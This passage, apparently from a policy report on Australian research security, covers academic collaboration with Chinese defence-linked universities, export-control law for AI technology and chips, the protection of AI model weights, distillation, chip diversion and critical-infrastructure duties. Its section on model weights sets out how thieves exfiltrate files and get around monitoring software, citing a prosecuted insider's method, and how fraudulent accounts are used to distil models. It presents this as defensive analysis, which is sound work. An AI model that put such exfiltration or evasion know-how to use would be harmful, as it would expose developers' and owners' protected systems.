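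Laurenceson and Sun (2026), who work at the same Sydney institute as Austin, argue that the Seven Sons are large public universities that do a great deal of fundamental research. But Joske (2019), in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, found that about half of their research spending went on defence and that just under 30% of their graduates who found jobs went into the defence sector. A joint paper with Harbin Institute of Technology, the most frequent partner, could therefore come from a missile programme or a civilian chemistry laboratory, and Strider counts both the same way.

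Laurenceson and Sun also ask why a Chinese agent would steal sensitive technology and then publish it in English with the Australian victim's name on it. This is a good argument against treating each of the 6,000 papers as a theft. It is a weaker argument against Strider's broader claim that open collaboration helps the PLA, because collaboration can help the PLA even when it is legal and public. Co-authors may also share code, failed experiments and practical advice that never appear in the paper.

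Strider's method cannot detect any of that. Strider acknowledges that some co-authors work closely together, while others never meet and each write a separate section. To show a harmful transfer, an investigator would need to know what the Australian side contributed, whether the Chinese side already had it, and whether it reached a weapons project or broke an export rule. Knowledge may also have flowed to Australia.

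The strongest evidence is in individual papers. In 2025, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, another PLA university and an Australian university published a method for making radio communication harder to detect. The method could protect privacy on civilian networks, but it also has an obvious military use. The paper deserves closer scrutiny than most of the other 6,000, though Strider does not show that it gave the PLA anything it lacked.

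Strider names AI as one of the shared topics but does not say how many of the papers are about it. One of its examples is a 2025 study of "multi-agent systems" by two Australian universities with Beijing Institute of Technology and a Chinese missile manufacturer. The "agents" are machines, such as vehicles or drones, that must coordinate their movements. The work could help control driverless cars or a swarm of military drones, but it is on the border between AI and control engineering, so a count of AI papers might leave it out.

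The number of joint papers has stayed roughly steady since 2020. Australia has no general ban on writing papers with these institutions, so a steady number doesn't show that anyone broke the rules, though Strider presents it as a sign that government action has not worked. Strider's similar report on the UK, *Chinese Government Exploiting UK Universities to Advance Military Technology* (2025), reports more than 8,000 joint publications and collaborations since 2020. Australia has fewer in total but considerably more per person.

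Strider sells this kind of intelligence, and its report invites readers to contact the company about its tools. Strider therefore has a commercial reason to make the collaboration sound alarming, but that doesn't make the count wrong. Anyone with a good publications database and the list of institutions could check it.

### The China Defence Universities Tracker

When the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) launched its tracker of Chinese universities' defence links in 2019, Joske placed 92 institutions in the "very high" risk category, 23 in "high" and 44 in "medium" or "low". Of the 87 civilian universities, 43 were in the top two categories. ASPI has since expanded the tracker to more than 200 entities.

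ASPI's researchers read Chinese university and government websites, media reports and foreign government pages. For each institution, they record factors such as the number of defence laboratories and defence research topics, partnerships with arms companies, its supervising agency and any known espionage. They combine these factors into one of four ratings, from low to very high. *The 2025 expansion* lists the factors but doesn't give their weights, though ASPI invites readers to ask for more detail.

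The ratings also reflect some case-by-case judgements. ASPI rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial claims in the South and East China Seas. Those links may matter to a foreign ministry, but they don't help determine whether a joint project on medical imaging could leak technology.

The tracker rates whole institutions, so a language teacher and a radar engineer at the same university get the same rating. ASPI says the tracker is "not a blacklist" and is not for profiling individuals, and notes that a summer language course needs less caution than a research partnership. It also warns that an institution missing from the database may still be risky. Used with these limits in mind, the tracker is a sensible starting point for checks, because few Australian universities have staff who can search Chinese-language sources for defence links.

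Governments have not always used the tracker this way. In 2019 Joske recommended that the Australian government use it when screening visa applicants and deciding on research grants. In 2020, a day after The Australian newspaper named 32 academics in a story about Chinese recruitment programs, the ARC wrote to universities about grant applicants with links to institutions that ASPI rated high risk.

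Pearls and Irritations' *Undue influence?* (2020), a hostile account of the episode, quotes the ARC's chief executive, Sue Thomas, who told a Senate committee that universities felt ASPI's research was "not a good source of information" and that she knew of no academics who had breached defence export controls. ASPI also apologised publicly to one academic who had no links to Chinese government research programs.

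Critics also object that the US State Department funded the 2019 launch. ASPI acknowledges the funding and says it produces the tracker independently. Since most of the evidence comes from Chinese institutions' own websites, the funding is a reason to check the ratings rather than dismiss them. But checking has become harder because some Chinese websites deleted pages that the tracker cites, and ASPI now charges for access, with three profiles free. A researcher whose partner has a bad rating may therefore have to pay to find out why. ASPI's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the charges pay for regular updates and protect its work from republication.

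### Loss, exposure and activity

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A$2.7–4.1 billion in itemised direct costs | Loss, estimated from surveys and assumptions |
| The other A$8.4 billion or more | Security spending, plus unpublished losses in federal agencies |
| Strider's 6,000 papers | Activity: open collaboration, most of it with the Seven Sons |
| An ASPI risk rating | Exposure: how close a possible partner is to China's military and security agencies |
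| ASIO's 24 disrupted operations | Activity: ASIO's own work against spies and foreign interference |

None of these figures is specific to AI. The nearest category in the Australian Institute of Criminology's estimate is stolen research on information and communication, which it values at A$25 million at most, or 4% of the stolen research. But the institute sorts research by its purpose, so it would count an AI system for reading X-rays as health research and one for finding ore as minerals research.

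Its business figures probably miss much of the AI sector. The estimate for cyber attacks leaves out companies with fewer than 20 employees, and many Australian AI companies are small. The estimate for stolen intellectual property measures lost profit, so the theft of a start-up's only valuable model adds nothing to it if the start-up has yet to make a profit.

Strider could most easily produce a figure for AI, because it already has the papers and could sort them by subject. That figure would show how much AI research Australians publish with these institutions, but not how much AI technology Australia has lost.

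## When is sharing AI knowledge or hardware an illegal export?

Strider's count of joint papers cannot show whether anyone broke Australian export law, because that law mostly does not restrict published civilian research. But giving a foreign colleague an unpublished design for certain technologies can be a crime, even if both people are in Australia.

The Customs Act 1901 covers physical exports, such as a crate of processors. The Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 covers technology and software that people pass on by email, by sharing a password or by explaining it aloud. Both laws rely mainly on the Defence and Strategic Goods List (DSGL) to define what is controlled. Defence Export Controls, a branch of the Department of Defence, issues the permits.

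Until 2024, the main offence in the 2012 Act, section 10, applied only when somebody in Australia supplied listed technology to somebody outside it. A supervisor might need a permit to email a design to a student overseas, but not to hand it to the same student in Brisbane. The *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* closed that gap and added three offences, in sections 10A, 10B and 10C. They took effect on 1 September 2024, but criminal penalties did not apply until a grace period ended on 1 March 2025. The maximum penalty for each is ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units, or both. That fine was A$782,500 when Corrs Chambers Westgarth summarised the changes in *Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act*, and it rises with the value of a penalty unit.

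### The new offences

Section 10A, the deemed export rule, makes it an offence to supply DSGL technology to a foreign person when both people are in Australia, unless the supplier has a permit or an exception applies. "Technology" includes software, and giving someone access counts as supplying it, so sharing a folder that contains it is enough. Companies also supply technology when they give it to their own employees.

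Prosecutors have to prove a person's state of mind as well as their actions. Defence Export Controls' *Guidance and Examples* (2024) describes someone with a permit to present controlled information at a company event, on condition that nobody from a particular country receives it. The presenter commits an offence by going ahead despite knowing that a citizen of that country is in the audience. A presenter who had no reason to suspect this would be much harder to convict. The only element for which prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge is the technical requirement that the supply falls within the federal parliament's constitutional powers. Nearly every supply meets this requirement, including anything sent over the internet.

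**Section 10B** covers what happens after a lawful export. In one of Defence's examples, an employee of a foreign company holds missile guidance system designs that were exported from Australia under a permit. The employee commits an offence by emailing the login details to someone in another country, even if neither person is Australian. The section applies only to military items and to dual-use items on two shorter lists, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List.

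Section 10B also has large gaps. The offence stops applying 12 months after the original export for military and Very Sensitive items, and after six months for Sensitive ones. Because New Zealand is on Australia's list of trusted countries, a firm there doesn't need an Australian permit to pass Sensitive or Very Sensitive dual-use technology to a company in a country not on the list. Australia relies on New Zealand's own controls to stop such transfers. In 2024 the government also removed two entries for computer software and technology from the Sensitive List, so section 10B has little bearing on AI outside weapons.

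**Section 10C** applies to Australians abroad who provide services, including training, that help foreign persons abroad design, build, repair or operate military items. An Australian engineer in the Gulf would need a permit to tune a military drone's targeting software, but not to improve a civilian drone, even if an army later bought it. The section exempts most services to people and organisations from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, provided they receive the help in one of those countries or Australia.

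The defence minister, or an official acting for the minister, can grant a permit if satisfied that the activity would not prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. For supplies inside Australia, which fall under section 10A, the regulations list three matters to weigh: the effect on the military strength of Australia or a potential adversary, the risk of the technology reaching a dangerous country or organisation, and the harm that a refusal would do to research and trade. For other supplies they list twelve, including the risk of serious human rights abuses. The minister can also consider such abuses in a section 10A case but does not have to, which is odd for a technology like face recognition that a government is more likely to use on its own citizens than in a war.

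One application can cover a whole project and several participants, but the minister decides separately whether to grant each participant a permit. A laboratory with a project permit does not have to apply again every time it updates its code. Permit holders must keep records for five years.

### Who is a non-exempt foreign person?

A foreign person is anyone who is not an Australian citizen, permanent resident, company or government body. Someone with both Australian and Iranian citizenship is an Australian person under the Act, and so is a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Australia.

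Many foreign people are exempt from section 10A. The Australian Department of Defence's *Section 10A* defines a non-exempt foreign person as someone who is from a country outside the Foreign Country List and has no recognised security clearance. Under the Act, permanent residence in a listed country is enough for exemption, so an Indian citizen who is a permanent resident of Germany is exempt.

The pre-reform list, which the government wrote for arms brokers, had 25 countries, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Most were European, and the others included Japan, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. The list did not include China, India, South Korea or Singapore. A new list replaced it in 2024, so universities need to check the current one.

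A recognised clearance is one from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States that allows access to secret information. In Australia that means Negative Vetting 1 or higher. Other exceptions cover police and many federal employees at work, and "build-to-print" manufacturing, where a supplier gives a workshop just enough information to make one component. These exceptions, and the one for listed countries, do not cover items on a separate list of excluded technologies.

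The exception for listed countries also requires both people to be in Australia. A German visitor can read controlled notes in Sydney, but sending them to her in Berlin comes under section 10, which exempts people from listed countries only if they work for the supplier. An example in Defence's guidance, in which an Australian gives a German living in Denmark access to controlled software, seems to contradict this. Anyone planning to rely on that example should ask first.

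### The test of fundamental research

The most important protection for universities is the exemption for fundamental research. The Parliament of Australia defined this as basic or applied research that passes two tests. The researchers must intend to make the results public, or the results must be of a kind that people normally publish or share widely. The results must also be free of any secrecy restriction, "however imposed", that has to do with Australia's or another country's security or defence.

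The earlier exemption covered only "basic scientific research", which excluded work with a specific practical aim. Much AI research has such an aim, so the new wording helps AI researchers. The exemption also now depends more on the researcher's circumstances than on the subject. For example, if two groups do the same experiment but one has a secrecy clause, only the other is exempt.

Defence's guidance carelessly joins the tests with "or" in three places, where the Act has "and". Under the Act, a researcher who plans to publish but has signed a defence secrecy agreement passes only one test and is not exempt.

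According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024), a restriction will typically come from a written arrangement, whether or not it is legally binding. Oral agreements are not meant to count. This gives researchers certainty, but a sponsor could also orally ask them to keep their work confidential without affecting the exemption.

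### An example: unpublished drone code

Suppose a doctoral student joins the Adelaide group whose code lets drones navigate without satellites. The student comes from a country outside the Foreign Country List and has no security clearance. The laboratory also has design notes on the method, and it plans to publish its results, which nobody has restricted. Can the supervisor show the student everything?

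1. **Is the work on the DSGL?** Plenty of drone code is not, and then section 10A does not apply. Defence Export Controls can assess it, but offers nothing like the tax office's binding rulings, as Defence Export Controls' *Compliance Session Response to Questions* (2025) explains. Suppose an assessment finds both the code and the notes in the dual-use part of the list, because they are for a drone with a range of 300 kilometres.
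2. **Is the student a non-exempt foreign person?** Yes.
3. **Would the supervisor be supplying anything?** Yes, by giving the student access to the files or explaining the unpublished method.
4. **Is it fundamental research?** The notes are, on these facts. The code may not be.

The code is a problem because of how Parliament worded the exemption. DSGL technology includes both "technology" and "software", but the Act excludes fundamental research only from "technology", which covers algorithms. Read literally, the Act lets the supervisor show the student the algorithm but requires a permit to show the program that runs it. Parliament may not have intended this, and Defence might well be lenient, but a cautious laboratory would ask Defence before sharing the code.

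Each row below changes one fact and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Permit for the notes? | Permit for the code? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes, read literally |
| A defence sponsor's contract restricts publication for security reasons | Yes | Yes |
| The student has a recognised security clearance | No | No |
| The student becomes an Australian permanent resident | No | No |
| The laboratory publishes the method but keeps the code private | No | Yes, read literally |
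| The laboratory publishes both | No | No |

The notes are still exempt if the Department of Defence pays for the work but lets the laboratory publish freely. Research that a company keeps secret for purely commercial reasons also passes the security test, but it may fail the publication test because nobody intends to publish it.

Publishing a paper lifts export controls only from the information in it. If the supervisor then explains which settings make the method work in high winds, and those settings aren't in the paper, that advice is unpublished technology and is exempt only if it is still part of fundamental research. Defence's guidance also excludes technology that nobody intends to publish from the exemption, so a laboratory that deliberately withholds the useful details risks losing the exemption for them.

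If the student flies home and logs in from there, section 10 applies instead of 10A, and officials would consider the longer list of twelve criteria. Carrying the files on a laptop is a physical export. Defence advises that the Act's research exemption does not cover physical exports, although notes in the DSGL separately exempt fundamental research from some controls.

The laboratory can publish its dual-use code online without a permit, because the Act requires approval only to publish military technology. However, it may need a permit to show the same code to one student before publication. Requiring officials to approve civilian papers before publication would remove this apparent absurdity, but it would harm open research far more than the current rule does.

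### What the list covers in AI

The DSGL has a military part and a dual-use part. According to Defence Export Controls' *Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2026), an item is military if it was designed or modified for military use, regardless of who later buys it. A general-purpose language model does not become a military item just because an army starts using it.

Most entries come from four international groups that agree on common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, is the most relevant to computing. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so new controls can be delayed or blocked. Australia can also add its own entries, which have a 9 after the letter in their code, as in 3A901.

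The current list, from 2024, has no entry specifically for AI processors, though a new entry covers certain CMOS chips. Nearly all modern processors are CMOS chips, but Defence expected the entry to have little effect, so its technical limits must exclude most of them. Other additions cover equipment for etching chips, specialised chip design software, quantum computers and the technology behind a new type of transistor. Defence expected most of the chip-making controls to affect hardly anyone, since Australia has no industry that exports what they cover.

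AI software can be controlled when somebody writes it for a listed product, such as a long-range drone, but ordinary AI software is not on the list just because it is AI. The list also covers software and technology for developing or making powerful computers, and this control starts at a lower level of computing power than the control on the computers themselves.

Neither the 2024 changes nor the proposals Defence presented in 2026 mention model weights. The weights of a model that steers a listed drone could still count as software, or as information needed to use the drone. No similar argument applies to the weights of a general-purpose chatbot, however capable it is.

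The minister has some powers over unlisted items, but they leave a gap. One allows the minister to stop unlisted goods from going to a foreign military, but only if they are physically exported. Another covers goods and services that might help a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Uploading an unlisted model for a foreign army to use in ordinary military planning would probably fall outside both powers, though sanctions could still prohibit it. In 2018 Defence proposed a power to require permits for important unlisted technology. Industry and universities objected that this would be opaque and costly, and the proposal went no further.

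### Why the computer threshold can miss AI servers

The DSGL rates computers by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), a measure of how fast they can do 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. In 2024 the government raised the threshold from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations per second).

The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* uses the same threshold and sets out the calculation:

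**APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ**

R is the peak rate at which each processor can add and multiply 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight, 0.9 for "vector processors" and 0.3 for all others. The calculation below uses 0.3 because graphics chips generally lack the particular set of wide registers that a vector processor must have. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero.

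Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, publishes the figures needed for two of its eight-chip servers, one using the H100 chip from 2022 and the other using the B300 from 2025.

| Server | 64-bit operations (trillion per second) | APP | 8-bit operations (trillion per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100 chips | 8 × 67 = 536 | 536 × 0.3 ≈ 161 | about 16,000 |
| Eight B300 chips | about 10 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | about 36,000 |

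The older server is far above 70 and the newer one is far below it. Using the higher weight of 0.9 would raise the B300 server only to 9, and its ordinary processors would add a few more points. Yet the B300 server does more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the older one, which is much closer to what AI companies want. Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit ability to make room for low-precision work, because neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin a physics simulation.

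The result for the H100 server assumes that its eight chips count as one machine, because fast links let each chip read the others' memory directly. If the chips were counted separately, each would score about 20 and fall below the threshold. Other parts of the DSGL, or American rules on re-export, might also require a permit for either server. But the 70-teraflop threshold is a very poor test of usefulness for AI.

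Defence seems to be considering export controls on AI hardware. *The DSGL* (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan, 2026), presented to exporters in April, describes planned changes including two entries, 3A902 and 4A902, that would control integrated circuits and graphics processors "with AI applications". These would be Australia's own entries rather than copies from an international group, and they were still under review. The presentation did not include the technical limits, which will determine whether the entries cover a few thousand data-centre chips or a university's ordinary workstations.

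Exporters were told to expect the new list within 12 to 18 months, which means in 2027. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) still had no successor in August 2026. The government aims to update the list every one to two years, but the last update took three, long enough for a generation of AI chips to be released and superseded.

### Trade without permits under AUKUS

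The 2024 Act also removed most permit requirements for trade with Australia's AUKUS partners. A supply needs no permit if the recipient is a citizen, permanent resident, company or public body of the United States or the United Kingdom, and receives it in Australia or either of those countries. An American engineer can therefore receive controlled code without a permit in Perth or Boston, but not in Singapore.

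This arrangement does not cover technologies on the government's excluded list, which largely matches similar American and British lists. It also does not cover items the government designates for the Australian Military Sales Program, which it uses to keep tighter control over Australia's own military technology. Exporters must still notify Defence before each transfer, according to the University of Queensland's *Important changes to export controls*.

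Exports from Britain and the United States to Australia depend on those countries' own laws. Britain has issued a general licence, and the United States exempts certain transfers between approved users.

Defence stopped accepting applications for its general licence for low-risk exports in February 2026, partly because the 2024 Act had made exports to the two partners easier. It had issued only two of these licences the year before, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *DEC retires Australian General Licence*.

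### Did the reform neglect research security?

The government wanted the new offences partly to secure the AUKUS exemption. The United States would relax its controls only for partners with comparable laws, and Australia had no deemed export offence. Walker-Munro (2024) argues in *A missed opportunity* that the pursuit of the exemption shaped the whole reform, and that the government focused on matching American law and hardly considered what universities needed to protect their research.

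Vivienne Thom's 2018 review found that people could pass on controlled technology in ways that needed no permit. One submission gave the example of an Australian organisation arranging an overseas trip and giving access there, which nothing seemed to prevent. The government accepted all nine of Thom's recommendations but had made no amendments by the time it announced AUKUS in 2021. Thom had also concluded that comparing Australian and American controls was not useful, but that comparison became central under AUKUS.

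Walker-Munro thinks export controls could do much more for research security, because they can restrict both the technology and the people who handle it. But he doubts that lists can keep up with new technology, and the APP threshold illustrates why. Other academics want to keep export controls out of research security altogether, arguing that nationality is a poor guide to risk and that tighter rules would damage open science.

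The government argues that the reform had two aims. The Office of Impact Analysis (2023) proposed to judge it by whether it created licence-free trade between the partners and prevented harmful transfers of controlled technology. The Department of Defence also expected much of Australia's existing work with other countries to continue as before. It can point to the wider research exemption, which it drafted in consultation with universities, and to the decision not to copy the much heavier American penalties.

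Section 10A helps with one weakness. Several of the Home Affairs cases involved visiting students and academics in fields with military uses, and a university now needs a permit before it gives such a visitor unpublished technology that is on the list. The section would have done much less in other cases, such as that of the academic with undisclosed posts at a foreign university and company. That academic may have been an Australian citizen or permanent resident, in which case colleagues could legally share anything with them. The academic would have broken export law only by passing listed technology on.

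Export offences punish the person who supplies technology, so they also don't cover what happened when the visitor filmed a restricted laboratory, because the laboratory never supplied anything. The visitor might commit an offence later by sending the film abroad, but only if it showed something on the list. So Walker-Munro is largely right. The reform added a useful check on what universities hand over but did little about deception, which many of the known cases relied on.

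Peter Tesch and Graeme Samuel reviewed the Act in 2023, and the government tabled their report only a week before the amendments passed, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012*. The Act requires another review two years after the new offences began, which will give Parliament another chance to examine the law. The two-year mark passed in September 2026, but no findings from that review or prosecutions under sections 10A, 10B or 10C appear to be public yet.

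## How are AI models, chips and company secrets secured?

Export controls apply to people who hand technology over, so they do little to stop someone from copying it without permission. Owners have to prevent that themselves. Australian law requires some data centres to plan for security risks and some universities to report cyber incidents, but there appears to be no general law requiring companies to protect AI model weights.

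### Model weights

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, but the finished weights fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. Someone who copies that file benefits from the training run and from the failed experiments before it. They still need chips to run the model and software to load it, though public software often works with small changes. They don't get the people who could build the next version, so the stolen copy loses value as other companies release better models.

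The cheapest defence is to keep few copies of the model file and limit who can access them. Most staff never need the file because they can query the model through an interface that returns only answers. For those who do, a company can require a second person to approve each copy.

Without the key, a thief can't read an encrypted drive. But a chip has to decrypt a model's weights to calculate with them, and whoever administers the machine may then be able to read them. Some recent AI chips can keep the decrypted weights in a part of memory that administrators can't normally read. This protection matters most to organisations that run models on someone else's hardware, as the university that was offered a foreign supercomputer would have done.

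A company can slow the theft of model weights by capping the rate at which data leaves the servers that hold them. The weights are a large file, but a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text, so the cap can delay a thief without customers noticing. The times below assume that a thief can use the whole connection.

| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
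| Model with a trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Model with 7 billion weights, two bytes each | 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| A set of adjustments to a public model | 100 megabytes | 1 second | 13 minutes |

The cap would give the owner of the largest model three months to notice the theft, but the owner of a small model would have much less time. Many Australian companies adapt models that others built, so the only part that is theirs may be a file like the one in the last row. They have to rely on the other defences.

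Monitoring software looks for unusual copying, but people who know how it works can get around it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also secretly involved with two technology companies in China. A check of outside jobs might have caught him sooner than the software did, but only if Google had repeated it after hiring him.

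In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which grades defences by the attackers they can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

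RAND expected its top security level to take years of investment and new research to reach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including caps on outgoing data and approval by two people. Anthropic aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state groups, but did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. This is probably closest to RAND's level 3.

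Nobody seems to have settled on a binding standard since. A later RAND report examined the rules for nuclear, chemical and health care companies for ideas on how to enforce one. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) named the theft of weights as a threat, but it was a call for information, so the government was still working out what to do. No developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets level 5.

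An Australian start-up with a model for sorting ore might reasonably settle for level 2. That is probably not enough for a Sydney data centre that stores a foreign laboratory's best model, because it attracts the same attackers as the laboratory.

### Distillation

Even if a company secures its model's weights perfectly, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This works best when the rival asks questions about something its own model does badly, such as writing code or planning a long task. If the answers show step-by-step reasoning, the rival's model can learn that too. The result is not an exact copy, and the rival still needs a decent model to start from.

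Distillation is also an ordinary technique. AI companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some makers of open models let anyone distil theirs. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's models in breach of its terms of service.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but published no figures. Anthropic gave some in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its AI model:

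| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 150,000 answers, or roughly 1% of the total. A model can still learn something from that many well-chosen answers, but the figure is weak evidence that DeepSeek owes its success to Claude. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it stands to benefit if the allegation is believed. It also has the account records, which outsiders do not. The warning from three US agencies in September 2026 shows that the American government takes the allegation seriously.

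The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a keen customer could reach in a few weeks. Ordinary network security, such as firewalls and passwords, does not help because it keeps out unauthorised users, and these accounts had working logins and received what the company sells. Limits on outgoing data don't help either, because the answers are small.

The company has to look for patterns across accounts instead, such as hundreds of them sharing a payment method or asking variations of the same question. It can also verify customers' identities, limit how much each can use and hide the model's detailed reasoning. These measures all annoy honest customers to some degree. An Australian company that sells access to a specialised medical or mapping model has the same problem, with far fewer staff to monitor accounts. Its contract can forbid distillation, which allows it to sue customers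 who breach the contract if it can identify them, but Australian law does not appear to require it to monitor for distillation.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A foreign buyer who cannot legally import advanced chips can get them through diversion, in which a company in a permitted country orders the chips and sends them on. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least US$160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Its members allegedly used false paperwork and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

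Smugglers could plausibly order AI chips through Australia, because it is a trusted American ally with many new data centres. No case of chips being diverted through Australia appears to be public. This may mean smugglers prefer places closer to China with busier ports, or that nobody has searched thoroughly.

Chip sellers and exporters are responsible for the first check. American rules still apply to many advanced chips after they leave the United States, so an Australian company may need American permission to send them on, and it must take warning signs about the buyer seriously. Australian sanctions law also applies, as does the DSGL if the hardware is on it. Sellers can compare serial numbers and visit the site where the chips are supposed to be. Some warning signs should be easy to spot, such as a new company with no website and no building able to power a thousand processors.

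Renting chips is simpler because they stay where they are. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. The arrangement was apparently legal. A company could do the same in Melbourne, and customs inspections would not detect it.

The operator of a data centre knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and how much power they draw. It usually doesn't know what the customer is training, and good privacy protections are meant to prevent it from finding out. The customer may also be a reseller. Australia appears to have no general law that makes cloud companies identify the final user or ask what the chips will be used for. Operators must avoid dealing with people and organisations under sanctions, and American suppliers may require further checks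 by contract. Otherwise, checking customers is good practice but not required. There appears to be no public Australian case of a foreign military or a banned company renting AI chips this way.

### The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is the main law that imposes security duties on privately owned data centres. It first covered ports and utilities, and Parliament extended it in 2021 and 2022 to other sectors, including data storage and higher education. Duties differ between sectors, and much of the commercial advice about universities misstates their duties.

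The regulator, the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), says in *SOCI Act 2018 for higher education and research* that universities have to report cyber incidents and notify their data providers, but "do not currently need to comply with the other positive security obligations". Publications from two vendors contradict this. CVCheck, which sells background checks, calls a risk management programme the hardest requirement for universities to meet in *How higher education providers are affected by changes to the SOCI Act*. SaltyCloud's *Australian Higher Education Information Security Risk Management Outlook, 2025 Brief* applies three duties to every organisation that owns or operates critical infrastructure.

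| Duty | Critical data centre | University with critical research | Ordinary AI start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register its ownership and operations | Yes | No | No |
| Report cyber incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep a written risk management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Follow the stricter risk rules of June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Tell outside data providers that they hold business critical data | Yes | Yes | No |

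The government left universities out of the risk programme because it accepted that the UFIT guidelines already served the same purpose, as Universities Australia noted with approval at the time. The government thus in effect accepted voluntary guidance in place of a binding requirement. CISC's *Risk Assessment Advisory for Critical Infrastructure* refers universities to the same guidelines.

The Act covers a university if it does research critical to defence, national security or another infrastructure sector. This probably includes most large research universities, but the law names only the Australian National University, in a rule.

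#### Which data centres count

According to CISC's *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*, a commercial data centre qualifies as a critical asset only if it is used wholly or mainly either to serve governments or bodies created by legislation, or to handle business critical data for the owner or operator of another critical asset, such as a power grid. The provider must also know that its centre is used this way. This is one reason for the duty to notify, since a provider that has received a notice can't easily claim ignorance.

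CISC's *Critical Infrastructure Asset Class Definition Guidance* defines business critical data as including personal information about at least 20,000 people, research and development on a critical asset, and the information needed to run one. This could include the weights of a model that balances the load on a power grid, but it excludes the weights of a general-purpose chatbot, even if they are valuable.

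Suppose a data centre in western Sydney rents nearly all its processors to an American AI laboratory, which uses them to train a model and serve it to Australian companies. The Act does not treat that centre as critical unless it qualifies on other grounds. The Act would cover an identical building next door that mainly stored tax records for the federal government. Parliament had essential services in mind when it extended the Act, and a trained model that somebody might steal doesn't fit that idea very well.

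#### What the duties involve

A critical data centre's risk programme must identify hazards and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Amendment (2025 Measures No. 1) Rules 2025* (2025) expanded the programme's scope to include risks to the confidentiality of systems that store business critical data, so it now clearly covers theft as well as disruption. A company that fails to keep or follow its programme faces a civil penalty of up to A$330,000, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre.

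The Act gives operators 12 hours to report an incident that significantly affects the asset's availability, and 72 hours to report other incidents. If a spy copies files without disrupting the asset, the 72-hour limit would normally apply.

According to CISC's web page, investors who own 10% or more of a data centre have all three main duties, but according to its guidance they only have to register. The guidance is more detailed, and it makes more sense because a minority investor can't run a data centre's security.

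The stricter rules began on 10 June 2026, and companies have until June 2027 or June 2028 to comply, depending on the requirement. *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Corrs, describes background checks or security clearances for critical workers, phishing-resistant logins, controls on remote access from overseas, and checks on whether a foreign government could influence a supplier. An owner of valuable model weights would want roughly the same protections from the data centre that hosts them. The rules apply to electricity, water, freight and several other sectors, but not to data centres. Home Affairs is likely to consult on extending them, and an independent review by Jill Slay has recommended a new definition of the higher education sector, so both gaps may close.

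The government is also planning separate standards for AI infrastructure. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that they would cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and organisations that train large models in Australia. Those organisations would have to meet minimum safety and security requirements and report certain AI incidents. Consultation closed on 9 October, and the government expects to legislate early in 2027, according to *AI in Australia's interests*, an announcement from the governing Australian Labor Party. This would be the first Australian law aimed directly at the security of AI training. How well it protects against theft will depend partly on whether the requirements cover stored model weights and whether operators have to know who their customers are.

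### ASD's 2026 threat report

ASD responded to 1,524 cyber incidents in the year to June 2026, up from 1,253 the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). ASD thinks the rise probably reflects better awareness and reporting. Incidents in the category that includes universities and research rose more slowly, from 352 to 383. That category also includes state governments, large companies and supply chains, so there is no separate figure for research.

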